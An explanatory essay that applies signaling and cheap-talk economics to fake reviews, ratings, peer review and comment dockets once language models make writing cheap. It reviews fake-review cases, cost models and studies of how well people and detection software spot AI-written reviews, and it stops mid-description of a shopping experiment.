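# Whether reputation and review systems survive cheap AI-written testimony

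## Why reviews, ratings and public comments are believed

A reputation system collects reports from people who have dealt with a seller or a product and shows them to people who have not. Online shops, travel sites and app stores use star ratings and short written reviews. Scientific peer review and the public comment files of government agencies are older and more formal, but they also collect testimony, meaning statements offered to strangers as reports of the writer's own experience, judgment or opinion. All of these systems treat testimony as evidence, even though readers can seldom check it.

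People have trusted reviews and public comments partly because they took effort to write. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that write text on request, have removed most of that effort. Whether such testimony can still serve as evidence depends on what else makes it credible, which differs a good deal between a star rating on a map listing and a referee's report.

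### The four systems

Consumer review sites such as Trustpilot, Google Maps and Tripadvisor let almost anyone with an account review a business, and retailers such as Amazon host reviews of the goods they sell. Shoppers rely on strangers' reviews because they cannot inspect the product themselves. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a paper for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, cites surveys in which reviews strongly influence the decisions of about 70% of consumers.

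Shoppers trusted reviews even though some were always fake. *Tackling Fake and Misleading Reviews*, a policy paper from the British consumer group Which?, cites government research that found 11 to 15% of reviews on widely used shopping platforms were fake in the product categories it covered. A reader who knew this could still choose better with reviews than without them, as long as most were honest. But Which? also found that fake and misleading reviews make people much more likely to pick a poor product.

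Apple's App Store and Google Play take ratings from people who have a store account and have installed the app. Written reviews are optional. People deciding whether to install the app often look at little more than the average rating.

In peer review, a journal editor or a conference's program committee invites a few researchers in the field to read a manuscript and report on it. The reviewers are usually unpaid and anonymous to the authors. The editor or committee weighs the reports and decides whether to publish. Large computer science conferences also ask for numerical scores, and they need so many reviewers that the organizers cannot know most of them personally.

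A comment docket is the public file of comments on an agency's proposed rule. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to publish most proposed rules, let the public respond in writing, and consider the responses. Anyone may comment, from a trade association to a retired teacher. Agency staff read the comments, and the agency must answer the significant points when it issues the final rule, because a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored them. The agency needs to answer an argument only once, even if a thousand letters make it, because comments are not counted as votes.

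### What an item used to cost

Posting a review, rating or public comment involved up to four burdens. The writer had to compose it, have an account or some other way to submit it, and have the experience or expertise it drew on. The writer also risked a ban, a penalty or a damaged reputation. For a manipulator, the corresponding costs are those of the text, the account, the purchase and the expected penalty. The attack cost is their sum for each item the system accepts.

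Few systems ever imposed all four.

| System | Writing | Account or admission | Experience or expertise | Being answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer review sites | A few sentences; nothing where a bare star rating is enough | A free account | A purchase or invitation for a verified review; nothing for an unverified one | Removal of the review, loss of the account |
| App stores | Nothing for a star rating | A store account | An installation, free for most apps | Removal of the rating, loss of the account |
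| Peer review | Hours of work on one manuscript | An invitation | Years of training, which the editor judges from a publication record | The editor knows the reviewer's name; the authors usually do not |
| Comment dockets | Nothing for a copied form letter; hours for a reasoned comment | None; the writer types in a name | None | Very little in practice |

Star ratings can be faked without writing any text, so AI writing does not make this kind of manipulation easier. Mothership's *Multiple Gain City outlets hit with fake 1-star reviews* (2026) describes an attack on a Singapore electronics chain. Strangers approached the chain's staff and offered to remove negative reviews. Fake one-star reviews with no comments then appeared on the pages of several outlets.

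Accounts cost money, but they can be reused. Which? found that brokers, who sell fake reviews, posted from old accounts with a genuine history and sold reviews from higher-status accounts such as Google's Local Guides. For the Which? investigation *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, Walsh set up a fake company, Gold Lion Labs, and bought reviews for it. The 19 Facebook profiles that praised the company had also reviewed 168 other businesses, so a broker can spread the cost of a profile over several jobs. Text was harder to reuse because the same paragraph on several pages gives investigators an easy lead, so a careful broker needed new text for each review.

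On public dockets, too, variety was hard to produce. Advocacy groups have long given their supporters form letters to send in by the thousand, and copying was easy long before LLMs. But staff can sort identical letters into one pile and deal with them together. A thousand different letters used to require roughly a thousand writers.

Writing and experience were also less separate than they appear in the table, and this probably explains more of the trust in reviews than effort alone does. A guest who stayed at a hotel knows that the lift was slow and that breakfast ended at nine, and can write that down in two minutes. Someone who was never there has to find out such details or make them up, and then do it again differently for the next review. Readers who took detail as a sign of experience were relying on detailed reports being harder for a liar to write than for an honest reviewer.

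LLMs narrow that gap. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) describes a Singapore investigation into a fake review service that had supplied about 100 businesses. According to the country's competition regulator, the operator used generative AI to vary the reviews' style and sentence structure and to add local details and small imperfections. A dashboard drew on each business's existing four- and five-star Google reviews so that the new ones would contain relevant details. Some of the fakes opened with doubts before turning to praise.

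Specific criticism in a peer review, such as pointing out the weak control in a second experiment, also used to show that the referee had read the manuscript, because one who hadn't could only be vague. A referee can now get such criticism from an LLM without reading the manuscript.

### Three distinctions

A fake review is one that reflects no real experience of the product or service, whoever or whatever wrote it. Arguments about AI and reviews often confuse fake reviews with AI-written ones. If a diner has a bad meal and asks ChatGPT to turn her notes into two polite paragraphs, her review is AI-written but honest. A tool that detected AI text perfectly would flag her review and miss every fake written by a human.

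Sources disagree on whether "fake" covers reviews that real customers write in exchange for a reward. In *The Fault in the Stars*, Oak and Shafiq (2021) studied Amazon sellers who give away a product in exchange for a positive review, and they call the results fake reviews by real customers. Which? classes such reviews as "misleading" because the reviewer did have the product. The narrower sense of "fake" is more useful for judging defenses, because a purchase check can stop someone who never bought the item but not a complicit buyer with a real order.

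Some fake reviews are also falsely attributed, meaning they appear under the name of a real person who did not agree to it. *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025), from Singapore's competition regulator, describes such a case. The company behind Lambency Detailing, a car-care brand, admitted to posting fake five-star reviews on its page for two years under the names of actual customers. The investigation began when one customer found reviews she had not authorized under her name and complained. Seven more customers then told the regulator that the same had happened to them. If the company had invented its reviewers, nobody could have complained that their name had been used. In docket comments, which are usually opinions and need not report any experience, false attribution is more useful to look for than fabricated experience.

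The last distinction is whether the system weighs an item for its content or counts it like a vote. In the Gold Lion Labs test, the researchers placed reviews through a broker, including one in French stating that both the company and its reviews were fake, followed by "Five stars!!!" Two different accounts posted it on Trustpilot within two days of each other. Anyone who read French would have given it no weight, but it still counted as a five-star review on the company's page. Walsh reports that the page reached 19 five-star reviews and a score of 4.6 within three weeks, against an average of 3.6 for its category.

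Counting also leaves businesses with few reviews exposed. Walsh spoke to a sole trader whose Facebook rating fell from five stars to below three overnight after 11 fake negative reviews. If the rating is a simple average, 11 one-star reviews can cause that drop only on a page with ten or fewer five-star reviews. They would barely change the average of a business with a thousand reviews.

By law and by custom, public comments and peer reviews are supposed to be weighed on their content, while app store ratings are almost entirely counted. Most consumer sites use both methods, since the site computes an average and shoppers read a handful of reviews. Material meant to be weighed is sometimes counted instead, as when a conference sorts papers by mean score or a politician cites the number of comments against a rule. AI-written text threatens both methods because it can add items to the count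 and make an empty item look like a considered one.

### The price of the text

LLM providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A 200-token review therefore runs to some 150 words. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) announced a small, cheap model that July at 60 cents per million output tokens, or $0.0006 per thousand. The cost of writing one review was then:

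200 tokens × $0.0006 ÷ 1,000 tokens = $0.00012

One dollar bought more than 8,000 reviews, not counting the instructions to the model. At 15 cents per million input tokens, a 400-token prompt added only $0.00006.

*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026), a study of Trustpilot, lists OpenAI's prices through 2023 and 2024. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, now costs 50 cents per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*), and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, costs $40 (OpenAI, *Flagship models*).

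| Date of price | Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of a 200-token review |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 | $0.0004 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $30.00 | $0.006 |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | $0.60 | $0.00012 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $0.0001 |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $40.00 | $0.008 |

The price of the cheapest text in the table has barely fallen since mid-2024, but that hardly matters here because even the best model writes a review for less than a cent. The figures leave out the extra tokens that newer models can use to reason before answering. OpenAI notes in a price guide for business customers that a higher reasoning effort can change the number of tokens used, and so the total cost. If Luna used ten times as many tokens, the review would cost a tenth of a cent.

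Walsh found brokers selling fake reviews for as little as £4 each. The investigation appears to date from 2022, before ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote the reviews. Four pounds is roughly five dollars, about 50,000 times the price of the same number of words from Luna.

That ratio is easy to misread because the £4 paid for a posted review, including the account behind it and a broker's margin, as well as the text. Suppose a writer earned $6 an hour and needed five minutes per review. The writing would then account for 50 cents of the roughly $5 price, and free text would cut the cost of an attack by about a tenth. The wage and the time are guesses, but the Singapore case also suggests that writing is a small part of the cost. Its operator had AI to write the reviews but still recruited people on Telegram and promised them money to post the text. AsiaOne gives his prices as $139 to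 $219 a package. He also offered to replace reviews that platforms took down, up to 30% of the number bought, so he seems to have expected to lose a fair share of them.

The calculation is different where writing was the main expense. Suppose a manuscript is 15,000 tokens long and a referee's report is 1,000. At OpenAI's list price for GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 per million input tokens, reading the paper costs 12 cents, and writing the report costs another 4. A conscientious referee spends hours on the same job. Outsiders still need an invitation to review, but an invited reviewer can hand the work to a model. A reasoned comment on a proposed rule costs about as much to generate, or somewhat more if the rule is long. Commenters need no purchase or invitation to post to a docket, so those few cents are close to the whole attack cost.

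## What theory predicts when writing becomes free

Decades before LLMs, economists explained why effort can make a person credible. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked what employers can learn from an applicant's education when they cannot observe ability. The answer depends less on how much time, money and effort education takes than on which applicants can get it with less, and the same is true of writing.

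### Signals that cost some people more than others

In Spence's worked example, less able applicants are worth 1 to the employer and abler ones are worth 2, regardless of education. Reaching education level y takes money, time and effort worth y for a less able applicant but only y/2 for an abler one. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold y* and 1 to everyone else.

- A less able applicant who reaches the threshold keeps 2 − y*, against 1 for not trying, and so stays out if y* is above 1.
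- An abler applicant keeps 2 − y*/2, and so goes ahead if y* is below 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly. If education cost everyone y, both groups would get it when the threshold was below 1 and neither would when it was above 1, so no threshold could separate them, however expensive education was.

A signal can still work if its cost falls somewhat. If education cost both groups a tenth as much, employers could still tell them apart by requiring ten times as much of it, with a threshold between 10 and 20. Readers of reviews can't raise the threshold this way, because nobody will read a review ten times as long. Once the cost is zero for everyone, no threshold can separate the groups.

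In a review system, the people with the lower cost are those who had the experience. LLMs weaken the signal by shrinking that advantage.

The best measurement of such a loss comes from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers name a price and send a short written proposal. They used an LLM to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the freelancer had spent on the proposal. Before LLMs, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job improved the freelancer's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailored proposals took effort then, and they predicted who would complete the job successfully. After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting success.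 Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then fitted a Spence-style model to the earlier data and simulated the same market with no written signal. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total surplus, the combined gain to both sides, fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time on proposals. Employers had little other evidence of ability, because the characteristics they could observe, including a worker's reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in it. A review site that can check purchases may have more evidence besides the text.

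Other studies of cover letters also find that AI helps weak writers most. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that access to Freelancer.com's AI tool improved tailoring and raised callbacks, and that letters improved most among people who had written poorly before. *Labor market signals* (2026) also reports larger gains for weaker applicants, but interview invitations did not rise because the LLM mostly improved standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs put more value on good letters written without AI.

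In Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that generative AI can either flatten signals or make skill easier to see. Skill could become easier to see if more skilled people got more out of the tool. The cover-letter results look more like flattening.

### What free messages can still convey

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that take no money or effort to send, and such messages can still be credible if the sender has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally would be bored in the easy job with high ability and miserable in the demanding job with low ability, she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because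 it pays more, Rayco learns nothing from her claim that her ability is high.

Most diners who review a restaurant are like the first Sally, since they gain nothing by sending strangers to a bad meal. An owner posing as a diner is like the second Sally and wants five stars regardless of the food.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out the cases in between, where the sender wants to exaggerate a little. Precise reports break down because the reader discounts them and the sender then inflates them further. Vague reports can survive because moving up to the next message would exaggerate more than the sender wants.

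The following example uses a formula from *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky, 2024). Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a reviewer wants readers to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. The most informative system then has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", from which readers infer an average quality of 0.15 and 0.65. A reviewer whose product is exactly 0.3 would like readers to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both averages, so reviewers choose the higher message only when quality is above 0.3. A third message becomes possible if the bias is below 1/12, while at a bias of 1/4 or more, even two are impossible. Slightly biased reviewers can therefore support a thumbs up or down but not a fine scale, even when writing is free.

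Distrust can also sustain itself. If readers ignore all reviews, reviewers have no reason to make them accurate, so readers are right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin show that this "babbling" outcome is always consistent with rational behavior, though they think it absurd where people share a language and have no reason to lie.

A reader can learn more from several senders than from one. Wolitzky describes cases in which a reader learns the whole truth from two biased senders by comparing their reports and, if they disagree, taking an action that both would dislike. But this works only if the senders are separate parties.

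### One party, many names

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, explained why separateness is so hard to establish. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files for one another and keep copies on several machines in case one fails. The copies offer no protection if all those machines belong to one attacker. Without a trusted authority to check identities, a member can test whether two others are distinct only by setting a task that one party could not do alone. Douceur proved several limits on such tests:

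- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass as ten members.
- If the tests do not all happen at once, the attacker can take them one after another and pass as any number.
- Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does not solve the problem, because an attacker with enough accepted identities can use them to admit unlimited others.

Asking each reviewer for an original paragraph used to work as a rough test of this kind, because one person can write only so many in a day. The test was always weak because reviews arrive over months, so one person could write them one at a time. LLMs have now removed the daily limit.

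The proof applies only where nobody has the authority to check identities. Amazon, Apple and Google can all demand a phone number or a payment card, and in future could demand a credential that each person can obtain only once. A docket that accepts any typed name is much closer to the networks in Douceur's paper.

A person can also use several names in succession, dropping each when it gets a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this as a game in which strangers meet at random. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, while a player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If names are permanent, players can punish cheats the next time they meet them, and nearly everyone cooperates. If new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer.

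The remedy is to treat newcomers badly. Veterans sometimes cheat them, and newcomers put up with it because doing so earns them a good reputation. Anyone who switches to a new identity has to start over as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does substantially better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. If a share α of the players leaves each round and is replaced, the average payoff is at most about 1 − α/(2 − α). With a tenth leaving, that is 0.95, against 1 under full cooperation. Honest newcomers bear most of this loss. On eBay, for example, new sellers may have to accept lower prices.

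If newcomers earn a site's trust through a long record of posts, an LLM can write those posts in bulk. A record of real purchases, or an account's age, is harder to fake, although some brokers already have old accounts. Entry fees would make a new name more expensive, but Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can keep poor honest people out.

### The manipulator's break-even point

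A manipulator has to decide whether each fake is worth posting. Let G be the gain from a fake that stays up and s the chance that it does. The costs per attempt are T for the text, A for the account, B for the purchase, net of anything recovered, and F for the expected penalty, which is the chance of a penalty times its size. Posting pays if:

s × G > T + A + B + F

Dividing the right-hand side by s gives the attack cost per accepted item. The figures below are invented, and "free text" means T is zero.

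| | Verified review | Unverified review | Reasoned docket comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text by a human writer | $0.50 | $0.50 | $20.00 |
| Account | $1.50 | $1.50 | $0 |
| Purchase | $4.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Expected penalty | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Chance of survival | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Attack cost, human text | $10.00 | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| Attack cost, free text | $9.29 | $4.00 | $0 |

Free writing removes one of the four costs of faking a verified review and lowers the total by 7%. This changes the manipulator's decision only if a surviving review is worth between $9.29 and $10. Writing was the only cost of a docket comment, so when it is free, any gain makes a comment worth posting.

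Better text might also raise s, since a moderator who looks for repeated phrases will miss fakes that are all different. If survival of the verified review rose from 70% to 80%, the attack cost would fall from $9.29 to $8.13, a bigger saving than free text alone brought. A platform that judges reviews mainly by their wording is therefore more vulnerable to LLMs than one that looks at accounts and payments.

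### How much a five-star review still tells the reader

Bayes' rule gives the effect on a reader who knows that some reviews are fake. The odds that a product is good, after a five-star review, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

chance of five stars if the product is good ÷ chance of five stars if it is bad

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that honest customers give five stars to a good product 60% of the time and to a bad one 20%. Every fake is a five-star review, and the share of fakes is the same for good and bad products. If 5% of reviews are fake, the chance that a review gives five stars is 0.95 × 60% + 5% = 62% for a good product and 0.95 × 20% + 5% = 24% for a bad one, a ratio of 2.58. After seeing one five-star review, a reader who began at even odds thinks the product is 72% likely to be good.

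| Fake share | Ratio | Chance the product is good after one five-star review | Five-star reviews needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 75% | 2 |
| 5% | 2.58 | 72% | 3 |
| 10% | 2.29 | 70% | 3 |
| 25% | 1.75 | 64% | 4 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 57% | 8 |

Even when half the reviews are fake, a five-star review is still some evidence, though weak, and a reader can compensate by reading more of them. The figures in the last column hold only if the reviews are independent, which eight posts from one broker are not. Lower ratings keep their full weight because nobody in this example fakes them. In practice some people do, as in the attack on the Singapore electronics chain.

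The result also depends on which firms buy the fakes. Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, proved that manipulation makes a forum more informative if better firms do more of it, and less informative if worse firms do. In the example above, suppose half the reviews of good products are fake and no reviews of bad ones are. A review then has an 80% chance of giving five stars if the product is good and a 20% chance if it is bad. The ratio is 4, which is higher than with no fakes. If instead half the reviews of bad products are fake and no reviews of good ones are, the chance is 60% for both, and readers can't use a five-star review to distinguish good products from bad ones.

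Better firms manipulate more where the payoff from doing so rises with quality, as it might if satisfied first-time buyers come back. But Hu, Liu and Sambamurthy (2010), in *Fraud detection in online consumer reviews*, looked for manipulation of book reviews by vendors, publishers and writers on Amazon and Barnes & Noble, and found that it seemed to decrease as a product's true quality rose, which is the harmful pattern.

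*Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006) explains why worse firms might post more fake praise and why readers can still learn something. In its model, two firms post disguised praise of their own products, informed customers post honest praise of the better one, and a shopper reads one message at random. The better firm needs fewer fakes because its customers praise it for free. The worse firm posts more, but because messages cost money, it posts too few to outnumber the honest messages and the better firm's fakes combined.

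In Mayzlin's model, each message has a flat cost, such as a poster's wage, plus a cost that rises with volume as the poster runs out of easy places to post. Suppose ten honest messages praise the better product, a sale is worth 600 and the flat cost is 10. The better firm then posts 2 fake messages praising its own product and the worse firm posts 8, so 12 of the 20 messages (60%) praise the better product. If the flat cost falls to zero, the firms post 8 and 12 fakes, and the share is still 60% (18 of 30). But if the rising cost also falls to a hundredth of its old level, they post about 118 and 122, and the share drops to 51%, barely better than chance. In this model, messages can stay informative when text is free, as long as something else, such as limits on accounts, makes posting in bulk expensive.

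### Does free text make reviews worthless?

AI has made writing nearly effortless, but this makes reviews worthless only if the effort of writing was what separated honest reviewers from dishonest ones. Freelancers' proposals did work that way, and referee reports and reasoned public comments probably did too. In detailed consumer reviews, effort was only part of what separated honest reviewers from dishonest ones, and in star ratings it played no role.

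The inference also holds only if nothing else keeps fakes out. A purchase check or a penalty still does on sites that actually impose one. Regulatory dockets have neither, but agencies weigh comments on their content. A flood of AI-written comments therefore wastes staff time more than it misleads staff, unless the comments report facts that only the commenter could know.

Fakes also don't have to crowd out honest reviews, because LLMs make writing easier for honest customers too, and each additional fake makes a five-star review less persuasive and so less worth buying. The risk is that honest customers stop posting. In Mayzlin's model, reviews cannot stay persuasive as the number of honest messages approaches zero.

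Even if half of all reviews are fake, they still help shoppers tell good products from bad ones when both have the same share of fakes. If the fakes are all on bad products, the same overall share can make the reviews uninformative. Shoppers therefore can't tell from a site's overall fake rate how much to trust a five-star review.

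## Experiments on whether people and software can spot AI-written reviews

AI-written fakes would do less damage if shoppers, or the platforms that host reviews, could recognize them. In experiments, people and general chatbots do no better than guessing. Software trained for the task does far better, but on a site with millions of short reviews, even a small error rate affects many honest customers.

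### People and chatbots as judges

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested people and chatbots on the same 50 product reviews. Half were picked at random from a sample of Amazon's home and kitchen reviews. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other half from product descriptions. After studying thousands of real reviews, the researchers wrote prompts that told the model to vary the length, use some slang and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

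In the first of three studies, 288 UK adults judged each review real or fake. They were right 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They judged 66% of the real reviews to be real, but also 64% of the fakes. Participants who were confident or knew LLMs well did no better than those who were hesitant or had never used one. *The Turing test of online reviews* (Kovács, 2024) reports a similar failure with reviews by GPT-4, even though participants could earn money for accuracy.

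In the second study, seven leading chatbots of early 2025 judged the same reviews three times each: o1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-Max. None scored above 50%. Overall they caught about 9% of the fakes, against 36% for people, because most of them called nearly every review real, and Grok-3 called every one real. The o1 model, which had written the fakes, caught one in 75 attempts. All seven models are now old, and each got a single standard prompt, so a newer model with better instructions might do better.

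The third study looked at which reviews people and chatbots misjudged. People were suspicious of praise. The more stars a real review gave, the fewer participants believed it (a correlation of −0.72), and the more stars a fake gave, the more of them caught it (0.75). This suspicion has some basis on a real site, where most fakes are positive, but it couldn't help in the experiment, where the fakes averaged slightly fewer stars than the real reviews (3.9 against 4.4). It also means people tend to believe fake complaints about a competitor. The chatbots instead tended to trust longer reviews, so they did better on long real reviews and worse on long fakes. A forger with an LLM can make a review longer for almost nothing.

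### What a trained detector does differently

Three years earlier, Salminen and colleagues (2022) had found that software could spot AI-written reviews much better than people could. According to *Mitigating Human and Computer Opinion Fraud via Contrastive Learning* (2023), they generated fake reviews with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained a classifier called fakeRoBERTa to separate them from real ones. The classifier was 96% accurate, while people barely beat chance.

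The two results are compatible because the software was doing different jobs. A chatbot asked to judge a single review has only general information about what reviews look like. A detector trained on thousands of texts of known origin can pick up small patterns in word choice that nobody would think to look for. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) found that a detector built on RoBERTa, a language model that developers often adapt to classify text, needed several thousand examples before it was accurate on GPT-2's Amazon reviews. Salminen's classifier also had an easier task than Meng's chatbots, because GPT-2 wrote much worse than o1 and the classifier had trained on GPT-2's output.

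To build such a detector, developers collect human writing, preferably from before ChatGPT, and have LLMs write counterparts on the same topics and of similar length. Without this matching, the detector might learn to recognize the topic instead. The detector learns to score each text, and the user picks the score above which a text counts as AI-written. Emi and Spero (2024), of the detection company Pangram Labs, then find human texts that the detector wrongly flags, generate AI counterparts, and train it again on both. They credit this method with much lower error rates on reviews, where human examples are plentiful.

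"Zero-shot" detectors skip this training. They use an existing language model to measure how predictable each token is, and flag text that is more predictable than human writing usually is. One of them, Binoculars, compares the predictions of two models.

Testers run a detector on texts of known origin and measure its detection rate (the share of AI texts it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of human texts it flags). Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises both rates.

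*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four LLMs. On Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human ones as AI-written and missed at most 0.5% of any model's. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 1.7% of the human reviews, and GPTZero 2.4%. The open-source detector, an old one trained on GPT-2 text, wrongly flagged 31%, so a platform's choice of detector matters a lot.

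The commercial figures probably make the detectors look slightly better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas tuned each threshold on the same texts they used for the test. The test also included only 200 human Amazon reviews, so Pangram's 0.5% represents one review and is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

### Short, edited and unfamiliar text

Reviews are difficult material because they are short. Meng and colleagues found an average of 30 words in their Amazon sample, or about 40 tokens. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to a detector whose score is an average over tokens. Averages vary more when there is less to average. If a developer sets the threshold on texts of n₀ tokens, and human writing has the same average score at every length, then:

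false positive rate at n tokens = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the number of standard deviations between the human average and the threshold. For a 1% false positive rate on 200-token texts, z is 2.33. At 50 tokens the standard deviation of the scores doubles, so the same threshold has a z of 1.16 and the false positive rate rises to 12%.

Real detectors only partly follow the formula. Janga and Zhan gave Binoculars a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, but it flagged 17% of them at 50 tokens and 29% at 10. A simpler detector flagged only 1% at 10 tokens because its scores for human writing drop on short texts, but this also made it miss more AI writing. Using a separate threshold for each length brought the false positive rate back to about 5%. Binoculars then caught 22% of AI texts at 50 tokens and 59% at 200. For the Amazon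 reviews among them, it caught 41% at 50 tokens and 85% at 200.

Trained detectors work better on short text. On Amazon reviews of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas measured false positive rates of 1.9% for Pangram and 3.0% for GPTZero, while Originality.ai returned no score for some of the passages. *READER* (2026) describes a detector that stays above 90% accuracy on passages shorter than 150 tokens, which is good for research but would still produce many errors on a large site. Referee reports are usually longer, so text length is less of a problem for scans of peer reviews, such as one at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

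Rewriting can also help AI text evade detectors. Jabarian and Imas put the AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to look human. GPTZero then missed 68% of GPT-4.1's Amazon reviews, Originality.ai 9% and Pangram 2.5%. A forger can also ask for a particular style from the start. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the versions of these three detectors available in June 2026 on text by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a plain prompt, each detector missed at most 2 of 297 passages. When the prompt included five passages by a human author to imitate, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The test passages were about 500 words long and none were reviews, but the Singapore operator's dashboard used much the same method, drawing on a business's existing reviews.

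Detectors can also fail on models they have never seen. Ozaman's *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested a trained detector on Kazakh. It caught 99.8% of AI texts of the kind it had trained on, but only 48% of those from KazLLM and 69% of those from Sherkala, two models built for Kazakh. Adding their text to the training data helped in one version of the detector, but in another version, which also had corrections for short text, detection fell to 41% and 44%. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that social media posts from larger models were harder to detect than those from smaller ones. Epoch AI's results suggest that commercial detectors kept up with plainly prompted English text at least until mid-2026, but its test predates the GPT-6 models.

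### Flags per million reviews

An error rate of 1 or 2% sounds low, but on most sites there are far more human-written reviews for it to apply to than AI-written ones. Suppose AI wrote 100,000 of a million reviews. At Jabarian and Imas's figures for Amazon reviews, Pangram would flag:

- 100,000 × 99.6% = 99,600 AI-written reviews
- 900,000 × 0.5% = 4,500 human-written reviews

About 4% of the detector's flags would be wrong. The table repeats the calculation for other detectors, and its last column gives the result if AI wrote only 10,000 of the million reviews. Detection rates for Pangram and GPTZero are averages over the four LLMs. The Binoculars figures are from Janga and Zhan and cover encyclopedia and news text as well as reviews.

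| Detector and text | Detection rate | False positive rate | Human-written reviews flagged, if AI wrote 10% | Wrong flags, if AI wrote 10% | Wrong flags, if AI wrote 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, Amazon reviews | 99.6% | 0.5% | 4,500 | 4% | 33% |
| Pangram, Amazon reviews under 50 words | 99.3% | 1.9% | 17,100 | 15% | 65% |
| GPTZero, Amazon reviews | 96.8% | 2.4% | 21,600 | 18% | 71% |
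| GPTZero, Amazon reviews under 50 words | 91.8% | 3.0% | 27,000 | 23% | 76% |
| Binoculars, 50-token texts | 21.6% | 5.0% | 45,000 | 68% | 96% |

If Pangram's true false positive rate on Amazon reviews were at the top of the plausible range, it would flag nearly 25,000 human-written reviews instead of 4,500. The errors may also mostly affect particular groups. Janga and Zhan cite a 2026 study of non-native academic writing in which 13 detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

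An AI-written review may describe a real purchase, so a correct flag can still fall on an honest customer. Suppose half of the 100,000 AI-written reviews describe real purchases and every human-written review is genuine. Pangram would then flag 49,800 genuine reviewers who had used AI and 4,500 who hadn't, so 52% of its flags would fall on honest people. Even a perfect detector would flag the 50,000 genuine reviewers who had used AI.

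Nobody knows the real proportion, and tests of this kind can't measure it. The researchers know which texts a model wrote because they had it generate them, but they don't know whether the people who wrote the human reviews had used the product. A few of Meng's 25 "real" reviews may have been paid for. Human-written fakes are a separate problem. *Decoding deception in the online marketplace*, by Salminen, Mustak and colleagues, looks for psychological and linguistic traces of lying in 3,070 reviews by 307 people.

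A platform that deleted every flagged review would therefore remove many honest reviews and keep the fakes that people wrote. A flag is more useful as a reason to check the purchase record or the account's behavior. Janga and Zhan advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

### What fake reviews do to buyers

Undetected fake reviews harm buyers only if they change what people choose. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues tested whether they do in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), an experiment that Which? funded. In February 2020, 10,000 UK adults shopped for headphones, a dashcam or a cordless vacuum cleaner on an imitation of Amazon. Each chose among five products at the same price. Which? had tested all five and rated one a "Best Buy" and one a "Don't Buy", but shoppers didn't see those ratings. Some shoppers won the product they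 had picked, which gave participants a reason to choose well.

The researchers divided the shoppers at random into six groups, which saw different information about the "Don't Buy" product.

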